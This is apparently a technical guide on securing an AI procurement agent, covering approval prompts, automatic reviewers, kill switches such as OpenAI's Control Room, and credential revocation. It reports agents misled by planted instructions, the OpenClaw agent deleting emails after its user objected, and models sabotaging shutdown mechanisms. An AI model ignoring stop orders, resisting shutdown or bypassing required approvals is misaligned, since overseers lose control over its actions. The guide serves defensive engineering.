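| Permitted | The matching sub-agent reads invoice 4471 | Allow |
| Permitted | The payment sub-agent pays $3,200 for invoice 4471 to the account on record | Allow |
| Permitted | The vendor-query sub-agent emails a vendor on record | Allow |
| Forbidden | Any sub-agent changes a vendor's bank details | Deny |
| Forbidden | The mail sub-agent releases a payment | Deny |
| Forbidden | The payment sub-agent pays an account that appears only in an invoice | Deny |
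| Forbidden | The payment sub-agent pays −$4,000 | Deny |
| Forbidden | Any sub-agent calls a tool that the policy doesn't mention | Deny |
| Borderline | The payment sub-agent pays exactly $5,000 | Allow |
| Borderline | The payment sub-agent pays $5,000.01 | Ask |
| Borderline | The payment sub-agent pays $4,000 to an account that received $4,000 yesterday | Ask |
| Borderline | Two payments of $4,000 to one account arrive at the same moment | Allow one, ask about the other |
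| Borderline | The payment sub-agent pays an invoice that another sub-agent edited after approval | Ask |
| Borderline | The payment sub-agent pays a vendor that the finance team suspended a minute ago | Deny |
| Borderline | The payment sub-agent pays $3,200 while the policy service is switched off | Deny |

The engineer should compare the gateway's answers with the finance system's records, because a gateway could return "deny" after it has forwarded the call. The engineer should also rerun these tests after every policy change, together with a complete Friday batch, because a policy can pass every test of a single call and still block a legitimate job halfway through, as the example of the two files showed.

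## Requiring human approval for risky actions

When the policy check returns "ask", the gateway holds the call until a person decides. People approve many harmful requests, especially when they have many to answer, so the operator should require approval only for actions where a refusal could prevent serious harm.

### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and wherever an error would be costly, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. For the procurement agent, the result might look like this:

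| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Little | Nothing to undo | No review |
| Email a vendor on record | Confusion, or a disclosed detail | Only by sending a correction | Supervision |
| Correct an invoice record | A wrong payment later | Yes, until someone pays the invoice | Supervision |
| Pay up to $5,000 from an approved batch | Up to $5,000 | Rarely, once the bank accepts it | Supervision |
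| Pay more than $5,000, or pay an invoice edited after approval | Up to the manager's $20,000 limit | Rarely, once the bank accepts it | Approval |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Every later payment to that vendor | Yes, except for payments already sent | Prohibition |

Whether an action can be undone depends on both the action and what happens next. If an agent changes the amount on an invoice, a clerk can restore the old amount, but not after the agent has paid the new one. The agent can therefore change the invoice without approval as long as it needs approval to make the payment.

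The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. A planted instruction could lead the agent to treat a payment as routine, and the agent may also misjudge without any attack. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI optimises its coding agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The operator can safely let the agent request extra approvals, but not skip required ones.

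### Approval, supervision or no review

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice distinguishes three levels of human involvement, as described by Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*:

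- Human in the loop: a person approves each action before it happens.
- Human on the loop: a person monitors the agent and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: the agent acts without human review.

The procurement agent acts so quickly that supervision works only if there is a delay between a call and its effect. The finance system could hold small payments for 30 minutes before sending them to the bank, so a clerk has time to cancel one. Emails could wait in an outbox for five minutes.

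The NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technical controls for higher-risk uses, with named people or groups responsible for the agent. The procurement agent needs at least a named approver and a deputy, or large payments will wait whenever the manager is away. Payments that need approval during an overnight run should wait until morning.

### One approval, from request to payment

Suppose the agent reaches invoice 4502, for $8,000, in Friday's batch. The payment is over the $5,000 limit, so at 10:00 the gateway holds the call and sends the accounts payable manager a request:

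| What the manager sees | Content |
|---|---|
| Original task | "Pay the approved invoices due on Friday" |
| Exact action | Release $8,000 to account 30917722 |
| Payee | A vendor on record; the account matches the vendor record |
| Supporting documents | Invoice 4502 and a purchase order for up to $8,000 |
| Relevant history | A sub-agent raised the invoice from $7,600 at 9:40 after the vendor emailed about delivery charges |
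| Consequence | The company pays $400 more than the original invoice and may be unable to recover it |

The person approving an action needs to see what the agent did earlier, because a harmless-looking action can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an approver who sees only those has no reason to refuse.

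Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and its combined effect with earlier steps, with links to the evidence. The details should come from the gateway's records, since a deceived agent could describe the payment misleadingly. In this case the manager opens the vendor's email, finds that the purchase order covers delivery, and approves the payment at 10:04. The gateway stores the approval:

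```
tool      release_payment
invoice   4502
account   30917722
amount    8000.00 USD
uses      1
expires   10:09
```

In the safest design, the gateway keeps the original call and forwards that copy, so the agent cannot change it. If the agent must resend the call, the gateway compares every argument with the approved version. For example, if the agent resends the call at 10:06 with the amount changed to $8,400, the gateway blocks it, cancels the first approval and sends the manager a new request that highlights the change. If the first approval stayed active, the agent could make both payments.

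Some payment tools take only an invoice number and look up the account themselves. If someone changed the vendor's bank details after approval, the tool call's arguments would stay the same, but the money could go to an account nobody approved. To prevent this, the finance system has to compare the actual account and amount with the approved ones just before it pays.

The five-minute expiry limits what else can change between approval and execution, such as the finance team suspending the vendor. Unanswered requests need a time limit too, perhaps an hour during the working day. After that, the gateway should treat them as refused, because treating silence as consent would let risky actions run without anyone approving them.

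### How people respond to frequent prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither source gives a sample size. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they consider a plan more carefully than a single command.

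Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would.

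Hossain and colleagues found that better prompts help. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four designs, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
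| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it gave a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this was uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in short sessions where half of requests were harmful. An approver who sees one bad payment a month would probably miss a larger share.

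People also approve actions that go beyond the task, even when they understand those actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan compared approval of every action, review by a model, and standing rules users wrote in advance. The reviewing model referred 10 of 18 actions to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. But according to a summary of the 113-person study in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the task.

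Too many approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of the same incidents, the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear.

### Automatic reviewers

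An automatic reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode skips review for read-only actions and edits to files within the project. For other actions, a fast first stage either approves the action or flags it for a slower stage that reasons about it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

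OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex works similarly. OpenAI says the feature changes who reviews an action but gives the agent no new permissions. The table shows the share of harmful actions that each system missed and the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocked.

| System and test | Sample | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic employees' real tool calls | 10,000 calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
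| Auto mode, real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 52 actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous instructions | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of exceeding the user's wishes | Not given | 9.7% | Not measured |

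The 81.0% figure comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or risks were not. Many of the misses were file edits that auto mode doesn't review. Among actions that did go to the reviewer, it still missed 70.3%. The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions from ordinary work, so both results can be right. An operator whose staff give vague instructions should expect a miss rate closer to the independent test's.

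The main argument for automatic reviewers is that they don't get tired. In the tester study, auto mode's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. They also save time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven, and Codex had to ask the user about only three.

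One objection is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes, particularly if they come from the same developer. Both might read "clean up the vendor list" as permission to delete vendors. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Neither company measured how often the agent and the reviewer made the same mistake. A reviewer from another developer might share fewer of the agent's errors, and fixed prohibitions would limit the damage from those they still shared.

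Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. To prevent such manipulation, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from its reviewer. But the reviewer then can't tell whether an account number came from the vendor record or from a forged invoice, so for the procurement agent, the gateway has to check the number's source separately.

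The tester study suggests that requiring approval from both a person and an automatic reviewer achieves little if the person is tired. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so 110 would have passed both. A person adds more when the requests are rare and informative. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

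### Choosing what deserves a prompt

At 100 calls a minute, requiring approval for 1% of calls would send the manager 60 requests an hour. The median time to answer prompts organised around consequences was 33.2 seconds, so at that pace the manager would spend about 33 minutes of every hour answering requests. The manager would also pass 50 requests within the first hour. Beyond that point, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

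A prompt is worth its cost if

*p × L × r > c*

where *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *r* is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses, and *c* is the cost of the approver's time. At $40 an hour, 33.2 seconds costs about $0.37.

Suppose one in 1,000 payments of $8,000 is wrong, and the manager refuses 76% of wrong payments, as volunteers did with the best prompt. Each prompt then prevents an average loss of about $6.08. If the manager is tired and refuses only 5%, each prompt prevents $0.40, which barely covers the cost of the manager's time. An email with a one in 100 chance of causing $10 of trouble isn't worth a prompt even at the higher refusal rate, because the prompt would prevent less than $0.08 of harm. Unnecessary email prompts also tire the manager, which makes the payment prompts less useful.

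Suppose the 60 hourly requests consist of 36 emails, 12 invoice corrections, six small payments that exceed the running total for a vendor, and six payments that are large or follow an edit. The operator can reduce them as follows:

| Requests | Per hour | New treatment | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to vendors on record | 36 | Automatic review and a five-minute delay | 0 |
| Invoice corrections | 12 | Approval only when the agent tries to pay the edited invoice | 0 |
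| Small payments over the running total | 6 | The manager approves them as part of the batch | 0 |
| Large payments and payments of edited invoices | 6 | Individual approval | 6 |

Approving a batch is a form of plan approval, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as one decision that replaces step-by-step prompts. The manager has to see every payee and amount in the batch, and the gateway has to treat any later change as a new request.

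Reviewing the remaining six requests would take just over three minutes an hour, and they add up to 48 over an eight-hour day. That number isn't proven to be safe, since even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If the manager's refusal rate falls during the day, the company can split the requests between two approvers.

### Testing the approvers

An engineer should first test the gateway on a copy of the finance system. After someone approves a payment, the engineer tries to submit it with the amount changed by one cent, then with a different account. With fresh approvals, the engineer tries to use one a second time and another after it expires. The gateway should refuse all four attempts.

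Testing the approvers requires a drill. The security reviewer adds a harmful but plausible request to the manager's normal queue, such as:

- an $8,000 invoice from a real vendor, with an account number that differs from the vendor record
- a renewal of the document-signing subscription, presented as an ordinary invoice
- an invoice that a sub-agent raised from $900 to $9,000 after an email from the vendor

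The gateway must block the planted payment even if the manager approves it. The manager should know that drills take place but not when. For each drill, the reviewer records the decision, the time it took and how many requests the manager had already answered that day. The reviewer also tracks how many legitimate requests the manager refuses, because a manager who refuses everything would pass every drill.

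A few successes prove little. If an approver refuses all of *n* planted requests, the 95% upper limit on the share they would miss is

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*.

A manager who refuses all ten planted requests could still miss about 26% of such requests, and one who refuses 30 out of 30 could still miss about 10%. At two drills a week, reaching 30 takes 15 weeks. If the manager approves a planted request, the operator should check what the approval prompt showed and how many requests came before it, change one of the two, and run the same drill again.

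## Stopping the agent's model and processes

A tired approver may let a wrong payment through, and an agent can also do harm with calls that need no approval. The operator then has to stop the agent while it is working. The table lists five ways to stop it, starting with the weakest.

| Method | What must cooperate | What may keep running | If a vendor hosts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it to stop in the chat | The model and the harness | Everything | Possible, but just as unreliable |
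| Interrupt the harness loop | The harness | Sub-agents and background commands | Only if the vendor provides a stop button |
| End the process or container | The operating system | Sub-agents elsewhere, queued jobs and restarts | Only the vendor can do it |
| Refuse it further model output | The server that controls access to the model | Ordinary programs, including scripts the agent wrote | Only the vendor can do it, unless model requests pass through the customer's gateway |
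| Block relaunch | Whatever starts the agent: schedulers, queues and restart software | Any copy already running | The customer can turn off its own schedules and triggers; the vendor controls the rest |

Blocking relaunch comes last because it makes the effects of the other methods permanent, but it can't stop a running agent by itself. None of the five methods cancels the agent's credentials, which stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

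### Telling the agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, gave the autonomous agent OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

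According to Dataconomy, the volume of email triggered a technical process that removed her instruction. Summaries of long conversations can similarly leave out a payment limit. The lost instruction explains why OpenClaw didn't ask before deleting, but not why it continued after she objected. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry, mentions repeated attempts to stop the agent remotely.

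A stop message can fail in several ways. The harness may hold new messages until the current turn ends, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. If the message reaches the model, the model may apply it to only one step, finish the task first, or lose track of the message later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs until OpenAI trained them to do better. An attacker could also plant an instruction to ignore requests to stop. In experiments, some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms despite instructions to allow the shutdown, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*.

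A stop has to work whatever the model outputs. The operator needs it most when the model isn't following instructions, and another instruction is least likely to help then. A clerk who sees a procurement agent paying the wrong account can still type "stop", but should at the same time order a stop by a method that doesn't depend on the model's output. If the agent replies that it has stopped, the clerk should check the logs, because the reply is also model output and may be wrong.

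### Interrupting the loop and ending the process

A stop button in the harness ends the agent's loop without relying on the model to stop. It works only if the harness responds, and a harness waiting for a slow tool may not check for a stop request until the tool returns. Sub-agents with their own loops and commands the agent started in the background may keep running.

A monitoring program can also interrupt the loop. For its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole run, rather than one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue. A pause suits doubtful cases because the agent can resume where it stopped.

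If the harness doesn't respond, an administrator can have the operating system end its process. On Linux, an ordinary termination request lets the program save its records first, but the program can ignore that request, which it can't do with a forced kill. For the procurement agent, the administrator could send the ordinary request, wait five seconds so that the harness can record which invoice it had reached, and then force the kill. During those five seconds, the agent could make about eight more calls.

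Ending a process does not always end the other processes it started. Running each agent in a container, an isolated environment for a program, is more reliable because stopping the container ends every process inside it. But the procurement agent's five sub-agents may each have their own container, possibly on different machines. The administrator then has to find every container, and a sub-agent in one they miss can keep working.

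### OpenAI's Control Room

An agent can't choose new actions without model output, so whoever controls access to the model can stop every part of the agent from doing so, including sub-agents nobody has found, although the processes may keep running. OpenAI announced a system that does this, Control Room, on November 9, 2026, weeks after one of its training runs continued for two and a half hours past an alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads across the company's research infrastructure.

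The system connects research jobs, such as training experiments and evaluations, to the inference engines that run the models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it authorises and stops a job:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique job ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs model output, it sends the ID to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If so, it generates the output.
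4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room a termination request with the ID, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. From then on, the job's requests for output fail.

OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

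The job ID is necessary because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains, one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Shutting down an engine would interrupt other people's work and could leave part of the job running elsewhere. Refusing the job ID stops that job on every engine without affecting other jobs.

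OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the jobs' code and change it often, so a bug in a single experiment could break a stop built into that code. There are far fewer versions of the inference code, and every request for output has to pass through it. However, someone could run an engine without the check, so OpenAI uses both conventional programs and agents to search continuously for such engines.

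### Why a stop can take 35 seconds

OpenAI says a job can keep progressing for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The engines cache authorisations because they handle so many requests, and a job can continue until its cached authorisation expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

The procurement agent can make 58 tool calls in 35 seconds at its usual rate. The limit also excludes the time spent noticing a problem and deciding to act. All of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning jobs on frontier models run with a monitor, another model that reviews everything the model in training does. The monitor can order a stop itself if the problem is serious enough. If it misses the problem, Control Room receives no order.

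Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it returns, so an attacker can't keep a job running by taking Control Room down. At launch, this applied to all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to its other research jobs within days. But a fault in Control Room can halt all of this research. An operator with the same design would have to accept the same risk, which is reasonable for payments that can wait an hour but harder to justify for an agent that handles urgent customer calls.

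### What Control Room leaves alone

Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research, not ChatGPT or the models that customers use through its API. OpenAI says the systems that serve customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model offline. A company that runs its procurement agent on an OpenAI model therefore can't use Control Room to stop the agent.

CIOL points out that, even in research, the program around the model may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model's output. This matters if the model has already written code for the program to execute. Suppose the procurement agent writes a script that releases forty payments, one every ten seconds, and someone cuts off the model after the fifth payment. The script needs no more model output, so it can release the other 35 over the next six minutes or so. To prevent this, the operator also has to end the process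 that runs the script.

A stop doesn't undo anything the agent did earlier. A vendor would still have the email the agent sent, and the bank would still have the first five payments. NDTV notes that Control Room only helps to stop further output after a decision to intervene, and doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky. OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

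### A model gateway for the procurement agent

A company can use the same design on a smaller scale by placing a gateway between its agents and the model provider. When a job starts, the gateway records it and gives it an ID:

```
job      7718
agent    procurement
task     Friday payment run
status   active
expires  12:00
```

The gateway forwards a model request only if it includes the ID of an active job. A stop order changes the job's status to "stopped", and the gateway then refuses every request with that ID. The gateway should also cut off any reply that is still arriving, because a reply that began before the stop could end with a request to release a payment.

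If each model request produces one tool call, the procurement agent makes only about 100 requests a minute. That is few enough for the gateway to look up the job's status every time instead of caching it, which avoids the 35-second delay. The job ID's expiry time is a safeguard in case nobody orders a stop. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". An expiring job ID applies the same idea to model output.

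Cutting off an agent's model access at the gateway works only if the agent has no other route to a model. The gateway should hold the provider's key, because a harness with its own key could contact the provider directly. The company's firewall can block other connections to model providers. MCP servers that call a model with their own keys need to send those calls through the gateway too, or they will still get model output after a stop.

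The agent must also not be able to change its own job's status, so the gateway should run on a separate machine and accept status changes only from named people and the monitoring system. The gateway should tie each job ID to the identities of the agents working on that job. Otherwise, a sub-agent whose request was refused could retry with another active job's ID.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

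Companies can also buy a product to stop agents. The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, which finds and monitors a company's agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports CrowdStrike's statement that the tool was available immediately and could end an agent where it runs. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* gives a narrower account of what was ready.

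| Function | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent at the gateway | Available |
| Stop the agent on the endpoint, the computer where it runs | Planned for "soon" |
| Keep the agent from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers | Announced, with no separate date |
| Cut off the agent's access to the company network | Announced, with no separate date |

Stopping an agent only at the gateway may leave its process running on its computer, where it could edit local files or run a script. Until the endpoint stop arrives, the operator needs another way to end that process. A buyer should also test the relaunch block and the network cut-off before relying on them.

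Control Room stops a job on whichever engines the job uses, whereas CrowdStrike's relaunch block applies only to particular computers. If the company blocks the procurement agent on one server, its restart software could start the agent again on a server that isn't blocked. The administrator therefore has to block the agent on every computer that can run it.

An authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch, and the product logs each use. OpenAI's monitors can trigger a stop without a person, and TechRadar mentions a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent automatically when its security score drops below a threshold. An automatic stop is faster, which matters when an agent can make 100 calls a minute, but a false alarm would interrupt legitimate payments. For the procurement agent, a monitor could pause the job automatically, and a person could then decide whether to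 end it.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, doing so in time and proving afterwards what it did. A list of running agents helps with this. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises companies to inventory their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload an identity. If the procurement agent appears in the inventory only as "Python process on server 12", the clerk who notices a wrong payment won't know what to stop.

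### Agents that a vendor hosts

When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer can't end its process and usually can't put a gateway in front of its model. IT Brew's article raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut off AI built into business software. The customer needs an answer before it connects the agent to its finance system.

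The customer should find out whether it can stop one run without the vendor's help, whether stopping the run also stops its sub-agents, and how long this takes. It should also ask whether suspending the agent cancels its schedule and queued work. If the customer can stop the agent only by opening a support ticket, an agent working at the procurement agent's rate could make 12,000 calls during a two-hour wait. In that case, the customer has to rely on cutting off the agent's access to company systems.

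The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to halt them. Even under the bill, a customer who wants to stop a single payment run would still need a control in the product or a promise in the contract.

### Stopping all five sub-agents

Suppose the company runs the procurement agent itself. At 10:12 on Friday, a clerk notices a payment to the wrong account. The main agent and its five sub-agents are running in separate containers, 12 approved payments are waiting in a queue, and another run is due at 2 a.m. The table compares two responses: ending only the main agent's process, or stopping job 7718 at the gateway and blocking the procurement agent from starting new jobs.

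| Part | After ending only the main process | After stopping the job and blocking the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Stops, until something restarts it | Gets no more model output |
| Five sub-agents | Continue | Get no more model output |
| 12 queued payments | A worker program sends them | The worker finds that the job has stopped and leaves them in the queue |
| Automatic restart | Starts a new main agent | The new copy can't register a job, so it gets no model output |
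| Run at 2 a.m. | Starts as usual | Can't register a job, so it gets no model output |

One order can stop all five sub-agents only if they share the main agent's job ID. If each sub-agent makes one call at a time, at most five calls can still be in progress when the order arrives. If each has a separate ID and the clerk needs a minute to find and stop each one, the sub-agents would make 100 calls in the first minute, then 80, 60, 40 and 20, or 300 in total. Any agents that the sub-agents start must also receive the shared ID.

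Large research computers have long worked this way. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a guide for users of Norway's national supercomputers, describes a command that takes one job ID, ends the main program and its subjobs, and removes them from the queue. The software can also list a job's subjobs, which would help the clerk confirm that nothing is still running.

Queued payments need their own check because the worker that sends them may be an ordinary program that runs without a model, in which case refusing model output won't stop it. Each queued payment should carry the ID of the job that created it, and the worker should look up that job's status just before sending the payment. If the worker checks only when it collects a group of 12, it could send the remaining payments after the stop.

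A stopped agent may also restart automatically. Companies often run software that restarts a program after a crash, and this software can treat a forced kill as a crash. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, normally replaces a deleted container if its settings require a copy to be running. The administrator has to set the required number of copies to zero, or the agent may soon be running again.

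A restarted agent could also register as a new job with a new ID, and the scheduled run would do the same at 2 a.m. Stopping job 7718 would affect neither. The gateway therefore needs to block the whole procurement agent and refuse new registrations until a person lifts the block. The administrator should also turn off the schedule, so that the agent doesn't start unexpectedly at 2 a.m. on the day after someone lifts the block.

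Giving each job its own ID and each agent its own block lets the clerk stop the payment run at once and leave the administrator to decide whether to block the agent. If all the company's agents shared one ID, one stop order would cover everything, but staff might hesitate to use it because stopping a wrong payment would also halt customer support.

### Testing a stop in the middle of a chain

An engineer tests the stop on a copy of the finance system, with a batch of 20 invoices and all five sub-agents working. A second, unrelated agent runs at the same time. After the procurement agent has paid the fifth invoice, the engineer orders a stop and blocks the agent, then checks the following:

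| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The gateway's log of model output | No output for the job after the stop order |
| The model provider's usage records | No requests from the job that bypassed the gateway |
| The list of running processes, after the engineer also ends the job's containers | No process from the job |
| The payment queue | The remaining payments are still there |
| A forced kill and a reboot of each machine | No new job registers and no model output follows |
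| The scheduled run, which the engineer moves forward to ten minutes after the stop | No new job registers and no model output follows |
| The unrelated agent | Still working |

The engineer should confirm that the procurement agent was producing output just before the stop order, because an agent that had already crashed would pass most of these checks. Checking the unrelated agent shows whether the stop affected only the right job. If the system caches authorisations, output may continue for as long as the design permits, but the engineer should measure that time instead of relying on the vendor's figure.

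The result can depend on when the stop order arrives, so the engineer should repeat the test while the model is partway through a reply, while a sub-agent is waiting for a tool, and while the main agent is starting a new sub-agent. A sub-agent that registers just as the stop takes effect may keep running if the gateway checks the job's status before the order arrives and issues the sub-agent's ID afterwards.

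In another run, the engineer changes the harness so that it ignores refusals and keeps requesting output. It should receive none, which shows that the stop doesn't depend on the agent's own software. The engineer also switches off the service that stores the jobs' status, and every model request should then fail. If the provider's records still show a request, some program has its own key to the model, and the engineer has to find that key and repeat the test without it.

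## Cutting off credentials, tool traffic and work already sent

After the clerk stops job 7718, the procurement agent gets no more model output, but its access tokens are still valid. A script the agent wrote earlier or an attacker who has copied the tokens could use them. The operator also has to cancel the credentials, block the agent's calls to company systems and deal with payments the agent has already sent.

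### Why a disabled account may still have access

Disabling an agent's account at the identity provider stops it from getting new tokens. Whether its existing tokens keep working depends on how each company system checks them.

Many access tokens are self-contained. Each one includes the agent's identity, its scopes and an expiry time, and the issuer signs it. A finance server can check the token without contacting the issuer, so disabling the agent's account doesn't stop the server from accepting a token that hasn't expired. Suppose the payment sub-agent gets a five-minute token at 10:10 and an administrator disables its account at 10:12. The server accepts the token until 10:15, which is long enough for 60 more calls at the sub-agent's usual rate.

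A server can instead check the token with its issuer each time the agent uses it. This check, called introspection in OAuth, returns whether the token is active.

| | The server verifies the token itself | The server asks the issuer at each use |
|---|---|---|
| After revocation | Accepts the token until it expires | Refuses the next call |
| If the issuer is unavailable | Keeps accepting valid tokens | Has to refuse every call, if it fails closed |
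| Extra work for the issuer | None | One lookup per call |

The procurement agent makes few enough calls that the finance server can check with the credential's issuer on every one. If the server stored the issuer's replies, revocation would not take effect until those replies expired, as with stored policy decisions.

If an administrator cancels only an access token, the client can use a refresh token to get another. The administrator should therefore withdraw the whole authorization, or at least cancel the refresh token first. The OAuth standard for revocation recommends that an issuer cancelling a refresh token also cancel the access tokens from the same authorization, if it supports this.

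An overnight agent that signs in as itself usually has no refresh token. It gets each new access token with its own key or password, so the administrator has to disable that credential or the agent's account.

### Shared signals between systems

The Shared Signals Framework (SSF), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an identity provider tell other systems that a user's or program's access has changed. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for this purpose, including one that tells a system to treat a session as revoked. With a finance system that supports both, a stop would work like this:

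1. The finance system subscribes to messages from the identity provider.
2. An administrator ends the payment sub-agent's session at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider sends the finance system a signed message that identifies the session.
4. The finance system verifies the signature, finds the session and refuses its tokens from then on.

The finance system can still verify tokens itself, without a lookup at the identity provider for every call, but it has to keep a list of revoked sessions and check each token against it. The two systems also have to use the same identifier for the agent, or the finance system can't identify which session to end. If the finance system collects messages once a minute instead of receiving them immediately, the procurement agent could make another 100 calls.

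The identity provider can't force the finance system to act on a message. Some products send these messages but don't act on the ones they receive. A buyer should ask whether the finance system accepts CAEP's session-revoked message and whether it then refuses existing tokens.

In September 2026 a dozen companies, including Okta, AWS, CrowdStrike and Google Cloud, formed the Blueprint Alliance to agree on a common design for securing agents. SC Media's *Okta*, an article about the alliance, reports that all members have committed to making their products work together through SSF, CAEP and other open standards. The operator would still have to check whether its finance system supports those standards.

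### Okta's procedure

Okta sells identity-provider software, including a product for managing agents. Its "kill switch" for an agent is a manual procedure, according to Okta. An administrator disables three components:

1. the AI agent record, which registers the agent with Okta
2. the linked application, which connects the agent to the people who use it
3. the authorization server, which issues access tokens for the system the agent calls

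Once its components are disabled, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately. It makes sense to disable the components first, because an agent that can still get tokens would replace the revoked ones.

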